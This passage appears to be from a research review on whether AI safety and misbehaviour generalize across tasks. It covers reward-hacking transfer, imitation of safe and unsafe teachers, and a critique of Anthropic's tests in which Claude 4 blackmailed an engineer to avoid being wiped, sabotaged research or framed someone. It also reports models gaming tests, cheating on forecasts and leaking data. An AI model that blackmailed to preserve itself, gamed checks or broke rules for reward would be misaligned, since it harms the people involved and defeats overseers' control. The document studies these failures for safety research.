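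The July researchers considered several reasons why they found even less spread. Both of their models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad examples, so the models were capable of it. The exploits in their study were more varied, and the researchers speculate that this variety may have taught the models only skills, whereas memorizing a few tricks may teach a model to see itself as a cheat. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. Alternatively, the synthetic documents may lead a model to associate hacking with a malicious character, though some misalignment also appeared in runs without documents. Khursheed and colleagues found less hacking on School of Reward Hacks in models first trained on a written constitution, so documents with different content may limit the spread.

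### Must safe behaviour spread in the same way?

Nearly all of these experiments measure how bad behaviour spreads. A developer who wants to make the office assistant safe needs to know how far good behaviour spreads, and the answer may be different. One reason is that a model that already behaves safely in 98 percent of runs can gain at most 2 points from safety training elsewhere, while harmful training could lower its score by dozens of points. Cheating may also carry over more easily, because "satisfy the test" is a similar idea in many environments, while safe conduct depends on local rules about who may see what. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* reports an experiment on the spread of safe behaviour, in which an agent that imitated a safe teacher made larger errors on new tasks than one that imitated an unsafe teacher.

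Beigi and colleagues measured how a defence transfers as well as how hacking transfers. Their defence, the Auditor, is a classifier that reads the internal state of the reward model, the network that scores answers during training. It estimates the probability A that a highly scored answer is genuinely good. The reward R then becomes R × A^γ, where a larger γ reduces the reward for suspicious answers more. The researchers trained the Auditor on one kind of hacking and used it against all three.

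| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Answer length in tokens | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |

An Auditor trained on either sycophancy or length defends against the other almost as well as against the one it was trained on. Against code gaming, an Auditor trained on sycophancy achieves only about 31 percent of the reduction that an Auditor trained on code gaming does. Yet code gaming was the kind of hacking that spread most strongly to the others, so the defence doesn't transfer in the same pattern as the hacking. The table can't show whether a model that learned honesty in one environment would be honest in another, because the Auditor is a detector that filters the reward and the model still trains in the environment where it needs to behave well.

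Khursheed and colleagues came closer to answering that question. While training models to hack coding tasks, they mixed in chat questions about a constitution and rewarded answers that followed it. Some of these questions were about not gaming a metric, and together they made up about a quarter of each training step. The models hacked ImpossibleBench as much as models trained without the questions. Good conduct in conversation didn't carry over to coding, but this was an unusually hard test because the models were also being rewarded for hacking the coding tasks.

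Shen's results are more encouraging. His tasks can all be completed within the stated rules, but breaking a rule increases the task reward. He trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on the task reward alone, and another on the same reward minus one point for any run with a violation. The penalty lets training distinguish following the rules from maximizing the task reward when the two conflict. Both copies trained only on a software-repair task, where the rule concerned valid test reports, and were then tested on allocating resources within an authorized allowance. The copy trained without the penalty committed a reward-increasing violation in 45.2 percent of 62 runs, and the copy trained with it did so in 27.4 percent. When the rules allowed more resources, the safer copy also did more useful work, so it wasn't safer just because it did less.

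In another test, Shen trained the copies on two resource tasks and moved them to a workflow where the requirements for evidence changed partway through. The penalty raised the share of runs completed without a violation from 53.1 to 89.1 percent, and both copies did all the useful work. When an approval message created new obligations, the share rose from 27.1 to 62.5 percent.

The copy trained without a penalty had learned to break rules, and some of that may have spread to the new tasks. Part of the gap in these comparisons could therefore come from rule-breaking that the penalty prevented, rather than from safe habits that spread. Comparing each copy with the model before either kind of training helps separate the two effects. Shen reports such a comparison for a new rule that gave each account its own allowance in a familiar resource task. The safer copy broke the rules profitably less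 often than the original model, so at least some good behaviour extended to a new rule.

Bad behaviour spread in Shen's experiments too. A copy trained only on resource tasks later built a forecasting model that used the test answers it was supposed to predict. The original model avoided doing this. In one set of 25 games, cheating rose from 32 to 68 percent, but Shen selected these games as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate the general rate.

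The evidence so far doesn't support inferring how safety training transfers between environments by inverting a matrix of how hacking transfers. A developer would have to measure the safety matrix separately, ideally with rows for safety training with and without conflict cases.

### Why the number of environments limits the inference

Suppose the developers of the office assistant test it in eight held-out environments, with 200 episodes in each. It acts unsafely in 30 percent of episodes overall, and the true rates in different environments have a standard deviation of 15 points. The developers want to know the average rate across environments of this kind, including the ones they didn't test. With k environments, n episodes in each, an average rate p and a standard deviation s between environments, the standard error is roughly

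SE = √( s²/k + p(1 − p)/(kn) )

The first term is 0.15² / 8, or about 0.0028. The second is 0.3 × 0.7 / 1,600, or about 0.0001. The standard error is therefore about 5.4 points. If the developers treated all 1,600 episodes as independent, they would leave out the first term and get 1.1 points.

Treating the 1,600 episodes as independent gives a 95 percent interval of about 28 to 32 percent. The correct calculation, which drops that assumption and also allows for having only eight environments, gives about 17 to 43 percent. The 1,600 episodes therefore give about as much precision as 71 independent ones would.

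Running more episodes in the same eight environments would barely reduce the standard error, which would still be 5.3 points with an unlimited number in each. Spreading the same 1,600 episodes over 16 environments would reduce it to 3.9 points. The formula assumes that the environments are drawn independently from the kind the developers care about. For example, ReDiR's test domains overlap, so they don't meet this assumption.

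When researchers compare a trained and an untrained agent in the same environments, they should use the spread of the differences between the two, which is often smaller than the spread of the rates but can still be large. In the skill matrix of Xi and colleagues, BabyAI training changed the other four scores by −18.3, −1.8, +5.6 and +1.6 points. The matrix shows a large drop in WebShop for one model, but it doesn't establish that BabyAI training does harm in general, because the average change of −3.2 points has a standard error of about 5.3.

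Results also vary between training runs. In experiments by Golechha and colleagues, Olmo 7B framed a colleague 65 percent of the time with one seed and 39 percent with another. If each row comes from a single training run, adding test environments can't show how much the row would change if the researchers trained the model again.

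## Imitating safe and unsafe teachers: is safety harder to generalize than skill?

An agent can often do an unfamiliar task but not do it safely. This could be because its training didn't cover such cases or because it learned the wrong values. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues propose a third cause. They argue that how to do a task safely depends on the task in a more complicated way than how to do it at all, so safety is harder to learn from examples. For instance, the office assistant can answer most suppliers' emails in much the same way, but whether it may attach a file depends on the file, the recipient, the contract between the two firms and what the manager has approved.

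### Earlier evidence from reinforcement learning

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) counted dangerous failures separately from harmless ones. Their agents moved around a 5-by-5 grid with one goal and one lava square. Agents that performed perfectly on the training grids still walked into lava on new ones, and the standard agent did so even after training on 1,000 grids. When agents missed the goal, they often ended up in the lava instead of running out of time.

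Averaging nine networks, or adding a classifier that blocked moves it predicted to be fatal, significantly reduced these deaths. But in a simplified CoinRun where lava was the only hazard, averaging five agents made no significant difference. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because an agent in CoinRun dies several steps after the bad jump, whereas in the grid it dies at once. Both games require the agent to avoid lava, so the comparison offers some evidence that safety transfers less well when the link between an action and its danger is more complicated.

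The problem also occurs in newer algorithms that enforce a safety limit during training. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) used eight such algorithms to train agents that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients. Agents that met the limit on the training patients frequently broke safety requirements on new patients, whose bodies responded differently in ways the agents couldn't observe. A filter that forecast blood sugar and discouraged risky recommendations restored much of the lost safety. But keeping blood sugar in a healthy range is both the agent's job and its main safety requirement, so this experiment can't show whether safety transfers worse than skill.

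### The same learner with two teachers

To compare safety with skill, Slutzky and colleagues trained two copies of the same learner by imitation, in which a student sees what a teacher does in many situations and learns to do the same. One copy learned from a safe teacher and the other from a teacher that did the same tasks but ignored safety. The researchers then measured how closely each student matched its own teacher on tasks neither student had practised.

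They distinguish two parts of safety. Risk avoidance means staying out of states the agent should never enter. For the office assistant, one such state might be an outgoing email with the client list attached. Risk handling means coping with a problem the agent can't prevent, such as a fraudulent email in the inbox.

The researchers compared imitation errors instead of task scores because safety rules can change the best achievable score. For example, an aircraft that flies around a restricted area arrives later even if it flies perfectly. But imitation error doesn't directly measure safety. A student can copy a safe pilot badly and still stay out of the restricted area, or copy the pilot closely and clip a corner of it.

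### Steep rules and the Lipschitz constant

The theory concerns how sharply the right behaviour changes when the task changes. A function's Lipschitz constant is its steepest rate of change between any two inputs:

Lip(f) = sup ‖f(V₁) − f(V₂)‖ / ‖V₁ − V₂‖

Here V₁ and V₂ are two tasks, f gives the teacher's behaviour on each, and "sup" is the largest value over all pairs (or the limit the values approach).

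Suppose the nearest training task is a distance δ from a new task. The teacher's behaviour on the two can differ by up to Lip(f) × δ, so a student that repeats what it learned on the nearest task can be wrong by that much. If the Lipschitz constant Lip(f) is ten times as large, the training tasks have to be ten times as close to give the same guarantee. That takes about ten times as many tasks if they vary in one respect, and about a thousand times as many if they vary in three.

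Slutzky and colleagues proved their result for linear-quadratic control, a standard problem in engineering. The state x might record how far each room in a building is from its target temperature. It changes at each step according to

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t

where u is the heating or cooling that the controller applies and w is a disturbance, such as a draught. The matrix A describes how much of a deviation persists, B how strongly the controls act, and D how disturbances enter. The controller pays a penalty xᵀQx for deviations and uᵀRu for using the controls. Q is the task, since it specifies how much each deviation matters, and R stays fixed. For each Q, both teachers choose a matrix K(Q) and apply the control u = K(Q)x. The unsafe teacher minimizes the average penalty under random disturbances. The safe teacher minimizes the worst penalty that any disturbances of limited total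 size could cause, a requirement known as H∞-robustness. This is a form of risk handling.

The difference is easier to see in a single room. Suppose 20 percent of any deviation persists to the next step, the controls act at full strength, and the control penalty is 1. Solving the standard equations then gives the correction each teacher applies per degree of deviation.

| Weight on deviations | Correction by the unsafe teacher | Correction by the safe teacher |
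|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.015 | 0.10 |
| 0.16 | 0.028 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 0.101 | 0.20 |

The safe teacher's correction rises quickly to 0.20, which cancels everything that would have persisted. At its steepest, the correction rises by 1.25 per unit of weight, compared with 0.21 for the unsafe teacher, so its Lipschitz constant is six times as large. In one dimension, the ratio is (1 + a)/a, where a is the share of a deviation that persists, which means the ratio is always greater than two.

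For systems with many dimensions, the main theorem is

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(K_unsafe)

‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch any state, and the other norms are defined the same way. The theorem has three conditions. First, deviations must die away fast enough even without control. Second, A, B and D must be symmetric and commute with one another and with R, which lets the problem split into separate one-dimensional problems. Third, α, a number between 0 and 1, must satisfy a mild technical condition. α is close to 1 when a single one-dimensional problem comes close to having the most persistent deviations, the strongest controls and the smallest penalty on control.

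The coefficient in front of Lip(K_unsafe) can be below one, in which case the theorem doesn't guarantee that the safe rule is steeper. In the single room, the coefficient is 1/(0.2 × 6), or about 0.83, although the true ratio is six. In one set of simulated systems that Slutzky and colleagues tested, the coefficient falls from about 4.9 to 0.7 as ‖A‖ rises from 0.05 to 0.35. They estimated the true ratio in each system by comparing thousands of tasks, and it was consistently above one, even in systems that broke the theorem's conditions.

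The theorem also addresses generalization only indirectly. Slutzky and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant as a stand-in for it and rely on earlier work to link the two. A steep rule can still be easy to learn. In the single room, the safe teacher's correction is a straight line up to a weight of 0.16, so a student that knew it was a line could determine it from two examples. Above 0.16 it is constant, while the unsafe teacher's correction more than triples by a weight of 1. If all the tasks were in that range, the safe teacher would be easier to imitate.

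### What the students got wrong

Slutzky and colleagues ran experiments in three settings to test whether trained students find the safe teacher harder to imitate.

| Setting and teacher | Error on tasks seen in training | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear control, safe | 2.16 | 4018.10 |
| Linear control, unsafe | 1.36 | 33.76 |
| Quadcopter, safe (avoids forbidden cubes) | 0.61 | 144.69 |
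| Quadcopter, safe (withstands wind) | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Quadcopter, unsafe | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Customer records, safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| Customer records, unsafe | 15.77 | 16.93 |

For customer records, the error is the percentage of the student's actions that don't exactly match the teacher's. In the other settings, it is the squared error relative to the size of the teacher's action, multiplied by 10,000. An error of 144.69 therefore means the student's action is typically off by about 12 percent of the size of the teacher's, and 24.81 means about 5 percent.

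The linear-control students in the table trained on 800 tasks. In another version, students learned the matrix K(Q) directly from 64,000 tasks, and the error on unseen tasks was still 1265.53 with the safe teacher and 14.16 with the unsafe one. The safe teacher's student fitted its training tasks more closely than the other student did, so a poor fit to those tasks doesn't explain its failure on new ones. With twice as many dimensions, however, it did worse than the other student on both training and unseen tasks.

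The quadcopter, a simulated drone with four rotors, has to fly to a target. The students trained on 30 targets and were tested on 10 others. One safe teacher flew around 25 forbidden cubes, and the other had trained against an opponent that pushed the drone with a force of up to a fifth of its weight.

Some of the error with forbidden cubes probably comes from a gap in training coverage. The student received its own position and motion and the target's location, but not the cubes' locations, so it could learn about the cubes only from the teacher's flights. If the route to a new target passes a cube that no training flight went near, the student has no information indicating that it should turn. But missing information about cubes can't explain the whole pattern, because the version with wind has no cubes and produced an even larger error.

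### Warnings in customer records

The third setting is the closest to the office assistant. The student, Meta's LLaMA-3.2 with 1 billion parameters, created and updated records in customer-management software through a simulated browser. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The prompt for its safe version contained seven rules, such as notifying the user before saving personal data and warning the user before entering a phone number that doesn't have ten digits. The student never saw these rules. There were 24 training tasks and 6 test tasks.

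The student that imitated the unsafe teacher did almost as well on new tasks as on familiar ones, while the error of the student that imitated the safe teacher rose by more than 9 percentage points. The safe teacher's demonstrations contained 2,673 actions and the unsafe teacher's 2,349, so about 12 percent of the safe teacher's actions were extra. If these were all warnings, warnings were equally common in every task, and both students got other actions wrong equally often, the safe teacher's student would have got about a fifth of the warnings wrong on familiar tasks and about nine tenths on new ones.

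It isn't clear what went wrong with those warnings. The student had to match the teacher's text exactly, so a correct warning in different words counted as an error, just like a missing one. The software has automatic checks for each safety rule, which would better measure how often the student behaved unsafely.

The student may even have learned a proxy. If nearly every training task that involved a contact record also involved personal data, "warn before saving a contact" would fit the examples as well as the real rule. A student that learned this proxy would warn unnecessarily when a new task changed only the contact's job title. Sorting the errors into missing, unneeded, badly timed and reworded warnings would help show whether the rules were too complicated for the student or it had learned simpler ones.

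### A slow coverage gap that looks like a wrong value

If safe behaviour is complicated, an agent would fail far from its training data even without a wrong value. These failures would look like those from a coverage gap, but extra data would reduce them more slowly. In the made-up model of the office assistant, the unsafe rate with a coverage gap was 0.6 × (1 − exp(−d)) at distance d. If the safe rule changes five times as steeply, so that the trained habit fades five times as fast, the rate becomes 0.6 × (1 − exp(−5d)). The table shows the unsafe rate in a conflict case as new training batches reduce the distance. A person reads every result in these batches, so the batches don't count against the proxy.

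| Distance to the nearest training environment | Ordinary coverage gap | Steep safe rule | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 60% | 55% |
| 1 | 38% | 60% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 55% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 6% | 24% | 55% |

A developer who stopped after the second batch, at a distance of 0.5, would find almost no improvement and might conclude that the assistant had learned a wrong value. A flat data-response curve is therefore weaker evidence for value misgeneralization than it would be if a coverage gap were the only alternative. Reviewed email, at a distance of 0.1, could still distinguish a steep rule from the proxy. The assistant would act unsafely there 24 percent of the time with a steep rule. With the proxy, it would do so only 5 percent of the time, because a person reads the result.

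Slutzky and colleagues never varied the number of training tasks while keeping everything else the same, so they didn't directly test how slowly extra data helps. Their two versions of linear control allow a rough comparison. The version with 80 times as many training tasks had about a third of the other's error when the teacher was safe, and a bit less than half when it was unsafe. Its students also learned K(Q) instead of individual actions, which could also have affected the error, but the comparison gives no sign that extra tasks help less when the teacher is safe. Anthropic has also reported large gains from a little data unlike the test. Those gains would be hard to explain if safe behaviour were always this complicated.

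Under the theory, safety can transfer well when the safe response is simple. The defence by Dai and colleagues transferred well to domains where the agent could stop every harmful task with the same "finish" command. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* also reports transfer, using a method called MOSAIC that trains agents to make a plan, explicitly check whether it is safe, and then act or refuse. The agents learn from comparisons between pairs of complete runs. On benchmarks unlike the training data, MOSAIC reduced harmful behaviour by up to 50 percent and maintained or improved performance on harmless tasks. The explicit check may make the safe rule simpler to learn. Slutzky and colleagues similarly suggest finding representations that simplify the relationship between a task and its safety requirements.

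The students in these experiments learned only by imitation, and the only language model among them was small. Larger models might infer the seven rules from far fewer examples, and developers often put such rules in the prompt anyway. The experiments also treat safety as following rules. They don't test whether an agent would break a rule it had learned if doing so helped it finish the task and nobody was watching.

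### A control with rules unrelated to safety

A safe teacher follows rules that an unsafe one doesn't, and any extra rules might be hard to extend to new tasks. In the quadcopter experiment, the student had no information that the cubes were dangerous. A teacher that flew around 25 harmless cubes for no reason would have produced the same training data and the same errors. The result is therefore about complicated behaviour in general.

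Language models could generalize safety rules differently from arbitrary ones, because pretraining may make a sensible safety rule easier to guess or may supply habits that work against it. Researchers could test this by adding a third teacher that follows equally complex rules unrelated to safety. The benchmark that Slutzky and colleagues adapted originally had some rules of this kind, such as filling in a person's job title before their first name. They removed these rules because breaking them does no harm, but that also makes the rules useful for a control.

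Rules about the order of fields would be too simple on their own, because they don't depend on what the fields contain. A rule to message the user before entering any phone number that ends in 7 or 8 would match the phone-number rule more closely. The two sets of rules should apply equally often, add the same number of actions and use equally predictable messages, and students should learn both about equally fast on familiar tasks. The comparison should stay within related tasks, since Xi and colleagues found that even skill transfers poorly between very different environments.

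If the error on new tasks also rises by about 9 points with the arbitrary rules, complexity is enough to explain the result. If it rises much less, something about the safety rules themselves makes them harder to transfer, such as a conflict with habits from pretraining. If it rises more, the model's existing knowledge probably helps it generalize the safety rules.

The same control would help in tests for a wrongly learned value. Researchers could train the office assistant to keep client lists confidential and to add a reference number to certain documents, making the conditions for each rule equally complicated. They could then test both behaviors in database work, with and without a person reading the results. If the assistant omits the reference numbers as often as it leaks client lists, the rules may be too complicated for it to extend to databases. If it keeps adding the reference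 numbers but leaks the lists only when nobody is reading, complexity is a poor explanation for the leaks.

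## Anthropic's diagnosis of blackmail by Claude 4: three hypotheses and their tests

Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4, a commercial model, resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs in one staged test. Anthropic had to explain this misconduct. Because the researchers worked at Anthropic, they could change one stage of the model's training and see how its behavior changed.

### The staged scenarios

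Kutasov and colleagues used three honeypot evaluations. In the blackmail scenario, the model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It reads that the company is about to wipe it and that Kyle, who is in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. It could threaten to expose the affair. In the second scenario, the model can sabotage cancer research, and in the third, it can frame someone for a crime. The misalignment rate is the share of runs in which the model takes the harmful option.

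Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models. Anthropic had pretrained these models before it published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data couldn't have included it.

The scenarios are both unfamiliar and tempting, like the office assistant's unread database work, so a high misalignment rate could result from either a coverage gap or a wrongly learned value. The researchers' changes to the scenarios and the training are more informative.

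### Three hypotheses and a missing fourth

Kutasov and colleagues began with three hypotheses about why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail. Its safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake. Another part of its training, such as capabilities training, might have generalized badly. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so the model never learned how to act in these scenarios and reverted to its pretraining prior. They now think the gaps were largely responsible. They think the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as an AI in such a story would be expected to act.

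The gap hypothesis is a version of the coverage explanation, while a mistake in the safety rewards would be a separate problem. Value misgeneralization could result from non-safety training, for example if the model learned from coding tasks to put finishing the job above everything else. But a model can also learn a wrong value from safety training in which every reward was correct, and the three hypotheses don't include that possibility.

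For instance, Claude 4 might have learned to pursue the goal in its system prompt unless a user asks for something harmful. Its safety training would rarely have penalized this proxy, because most of the prompts were harmful user requests with a brief system prompt or none. In the blackmail scenario, no user asks for anything harmful, and blackmail serves the goal in the system prompt. Evidence that flawed rewards and bad generalization from other training didn't cause the blackmail therefore doesn't establish that the model lacked training coverage.

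The simplest evidence for a gap in training coverage is that the safety training included almost no tool use. Chat data alone had been enough for earlier models, which people mainly used in chat. Kutasov and colleagues also note that better-written safety examples reduced misalignment. Both facts show that the old data left something out, but that would also have to be true if the model had learned a proxy for the intended values.

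### Changing the AI's name

Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged the cancer research significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues infer that some of the model's safe behaviour is tied to the Claude character, and that a model playing a different AI relies more on what pretraining taught it about AIs in general.

Other developers also treat a stable identity as a safety measure. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developer Reflection trained its model to remain Beam, a helpful AI assistant, even when a user tries to change its identity. Half of the initial examples used only a generic system prompt, so the model had to keep its identity without a reminder.

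The name effect is also consistent with a wrongly learned value. A model that is always Claude in training could learn "Claude behaves well" instead of "behave well", and the two differ only when it plays someone else. This is plausible because another Anthropic result suggests that a model can learn what Claude values without fully adopting those values. After training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave, models gave different answers when asked what they thought and what Claude thought. The difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

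A value tied to the AI's name can't fully explain the results, though, because the misalignment rate was still quite high when the AI was called Claude. A gap in training coverage explains this more easily, since the scenario is unfamiliar whatever the AI is called.

Renaming the AI in ordinary chat would help distinguish the two readings. Safety training covered harmful chat requests thoroughly, so if the problem is a coverage gap, a new name should make little difference. If the model's good conduct depends on being Claude, it should refuse these requests less often under another name. Researchers could also keep the new name in the sabotage scenario but tell the model that it is Claude, working under a product name. If the sabotage rate then fell to the rate for Claude, the model's identity would matter more than the unfamiliar name.

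### Stories about well-behaved AIs

If Claude 4 was falling back on its pretraining prior, changing the prior should change its behaviour without any new safety examples. To test this, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on about 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of fictional stories, then fine-tuned it on generic chat transcripts. A comparison model received only the fine-tuning. They generated the stories by giving a pretrained model the constitution and prompting it to write fiction about a superintelligent AI that follows it. The stories weren't written to be about blackmail or the other honeypots, but the misalignment rate still fell significantly.

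In a later experiment, the researchers added about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to a larger set of training documents. These stories also narrated the AI's thoughts and feelings, such as how it handled self-criticism or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Adding them reduced blackmail and other misconduct in honeypot tests by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with training on the other documents alone. The researchers don't know which features of the stories mattered, but they think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

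These results are good evidence that text without tool calls can change how a model acts with tools. In the made-up model of the office assistant, the stories would lower the 60 percent ceiling on unsafe actions without changing the distance to the nearest safety training.

But the stories may also have taught the model a better value. They show powerful AIs acting on the constitution's principles, probably including situations where a narrower value would lead to different behavior. If a model would otherwise learn to behave well only under supervision, a story about an AI that behaves well unsupervised provides evidence against that narrower value. Researchers could compare two sets of stories that differ only in whether anyone is watching the AI. If both sets helped equally, the stories would probably have changed the model's general expectations of AIs. If only the unsupervised stories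 helped, that would support the value explanation.

Anthropic made a stronger claim on social media, where it traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes that the research supports this claim. "Hyperstition" here means the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it about.

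In the discussion below the essay, its author gives two other possible causes of the blackmail that fit the results of the story experiment. The model may have drawn on stories about human blackmailers and cast itself as a disgruntled employee. Or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power, and it expected blackmail to help it gain some. In either case, training on many stories about good AIs could have suppressed the blackmail even though its cause was unrelated to them. In the CoinRun experiments, too, added data fixed a failure even though a wrong goal had caused it.

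One commenter replied that the story result still shows that the pretraining prior affects behaviour, and that a fix can work without addressing the cause. This is a fair defence of the prior's influence, but it doesn't show that fiction about evil AIs was the source of the behaviour. A third set of stories, about people who resist the temptation to blackmail, would help to test that. If those stories worked as well as the ones about AIs, the model's expectations of AIs in particular would matter less.

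### Removing and adding text about AI from the start

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the influence of text about AI more directly by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed most documents about AI and most portrayals of menacing non-human intelligences, about 9 percent of the pretraining data. Two more models got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, that showed AIs behaving either badly or well.

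The researchers then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. They had written synthetic documents about situations like those in one set of scenarios, and held out a second set. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Pretraining data | Questions with related documents | Held-out questions |
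|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, including on the held-out questions, which supports the result of the story experiment. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Adding more of them made no difference on the held-out questions, and a model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 45 and 51 percent may partly reflect random choice. Removing most of the text about AI eliminated less than half of the misaligned choices on both sets, so this text can't be their only source.

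Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, including safety examples, and the advantage from pretraining lasted. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time on the first set of questions, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. However, post-training made the model trained on good examples slightly worse. The researchers attribute this to safety data about toxic or dangerous requests, which had little to do with the deception and power-seeking in the questions. That explanation is consistent with a coverage gap in the safety training.

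After post-training, the model that had seen extra documents about badly behaved AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. This fits the fallback account badly, because if both models were falling back on their priors, the first should have made at least as many. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. The models only had to choose between two written options, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do over many steps with tools.

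### Reinforcement learning from four starting points

Kutasov and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to test whether post-training had caused the problem. They prepared four snapshots of a small, Haiku-class model. The baseline had only generic fine-tuning on chat and agentic transcripts, mostly harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding. The other three first trained on documents about the constitution and then received different fine-tuning:

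- the same generic data as the baseline
- high-quality examples of harmless behaviour
- examples of answering questions about the model's values and beliefs in line with the constitution.

All four then went through reinforcement learning in environments that target harmlessness. The snapshots that started out better aligned remained so, both in avoiding misconduct and in actively admirable behaviour. The baseline improved too. The researchers conclude that neither the safety rewards nor bad generalization from other training caused the problem.

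In a shorter account of the work, Kutasov and colleagues describe a scaled-down version of post-training that focused on safety data. The misalignment rate fell only slightly and levelled off early. This is reasonable evidence against the hypothesis that flawed safety rewards caused the blackmail, because more training on such rewards should have made blackmail more common. The argument assumes that the training environments were similar to those used for Claude 4.

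The snapshot experiment is a much weaker test of whether capability training caused the blackmail, because its reinforcement learning used only environments that the researchers expected to reduce misalignment. Suppose that a model blackmails in 20 percent of runs before reinforcement learning, that capability training raises this to 60 percent, and that harmlessness training lowers the rate by 5 percentage points whatever the starting rate. With harmlessness training alone, the rate would fall from 20 to 15 percent. This would look like a success, even though capability training caused most of the blackmail in the full model.

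Other work gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. OpenAI suspects that its training had reinforced cheating in the agents that broke into Hugging Face. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic transcripts of tool use raised its rate of leaking information in a honeypot from 4.6 to about 24 percent, and that filtering the transcripts didn't meaningfully reduce the leaks. But blackmail stayed below 3 percent, so this kind of training doesn't necessarily produce the behaviour seen in Claude 4.

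A different experiment gives Anthropic better evidence against capability training as the cause. A model with only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining blackmailed in more than 60 percent of runs. It had not gone through reinforcement learning itself, so reinforcement learning can't be necessary for a high rate. But Kutasov and colleagues took its fine-tuning transcripts from a production reinforcement-learning run, and a model can pick up habits from such transcripts. Fine-tuning a copy on transcripts written by people would remove that doubt.

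To test whether capability training itself increases blackmail, the researchers could train copies of the baseline for capability, harmlessness or both, and measure blackmail throughout. They describe a similar comparison, with and without a suspect environment, as a simple way to test a cause. If blackmail rose after capability training, they could remove the exploitable flaws in its scoring, as Golechha and colleagues did with their coding tasks, and repeat the run. If the rise then disappeared, that would suggest it came from what the model had learned by cheating.

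Even if these runs ruled out capability training as the cause, they wouldn't distinguish a coverage gap from a proxy learned from the safety data. Under either explanation, misalignment should level off early if the added training consists only of familiar chats. An early lead could also last, because training that doesn't include the relevant situations has little effect on the model's behavior in them.

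### Tools that the model never needs

The tool-definition experiment changed the safety training. Kutasov and colleagues started with the base model for Claude Sonnet 4, did some supervised fine-tuning, and then ran reinforcement learning on several mixes of environments. The simplest environments covered many topics, but usually consisted of a harmful request or a jailbreak (an attempt to bypass the model's refusals) in the user's message, with little or no system prompt.

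The second version of these environments kept the same user messages but added the unused tool definitions and more varied system prompts. Some of these prompts were written to make helping with the harmful request seem acceptable. A human user still took part in every conversation, so the model got no practice acting on its own.

Mixing these environments with the simple ones made the honeypot scores improve faster, by a small but significant amount. The post's introduction calls this a substantial reduction in misalignment, which is stronger than the detailed results support. Faster improvement also doesn't show that the model would end up safer after longer training.

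If the cause is a coverage gap, training on prompts that list tools should bring some improvement, because those prompts look more like a honeypot than bare chat messages do. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* found that merely listing tools made models refuse less often. Training models to refuse while tools are listed could fix that particular weakness.

The value explanation also predicts the improvement. Claude 4 had almost no safety training with tools, while its other training included tool use on ordinary tasks. The model could therefore have learned to be careful when it has no tools and to simply complete the task when it does. A harmful request with tools attached is a conflict case for this proxy, even if the tools are useless. Penalizing compliance in such cases would break the link the model had learned between having no tools and needing to be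 careful.

The new system prompts may have had a similar effect. If a prompt permits a harmful request but training still penalizes helping, the model can't earn the reward by following the prompt. Such examples distinguish the intended behavior from the proxy of pursuing the system prompt's goals, which matters in the blackmail scenario.

The result counts slightly against one proxy, that the model had learned to behave well only when a person is in the conversation. Such a model would have had no reason to change in the new environments, because a person was always present. It would therefore not be expected to improve any faster on the honeypots, which test the model when it acts autonomously.

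Kutasov and colleagues changed the tools and the system prompts together, so an obvious next step would be to train one copy of the model with only the tools changed and another with only the system prompts changed. A third copy could get an equally long list of something irrelevant, such as products in a catalogue, to test whether any clutter in the prompt has the same effect.

If tools matter by themselves, researchers could attach only one kind, such as a calendar, during training and then test honeypots that use calendars, email and databases. The gains should be similar for all three if training broke a general link between tools and carelessness, but largest for calendars if it mainly made the training tool more familiar. The tests would need similar temptations and similar rates of unsafe behavior before training, or differences between them could produce the same pattern.

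### How far the diagnosis reaches

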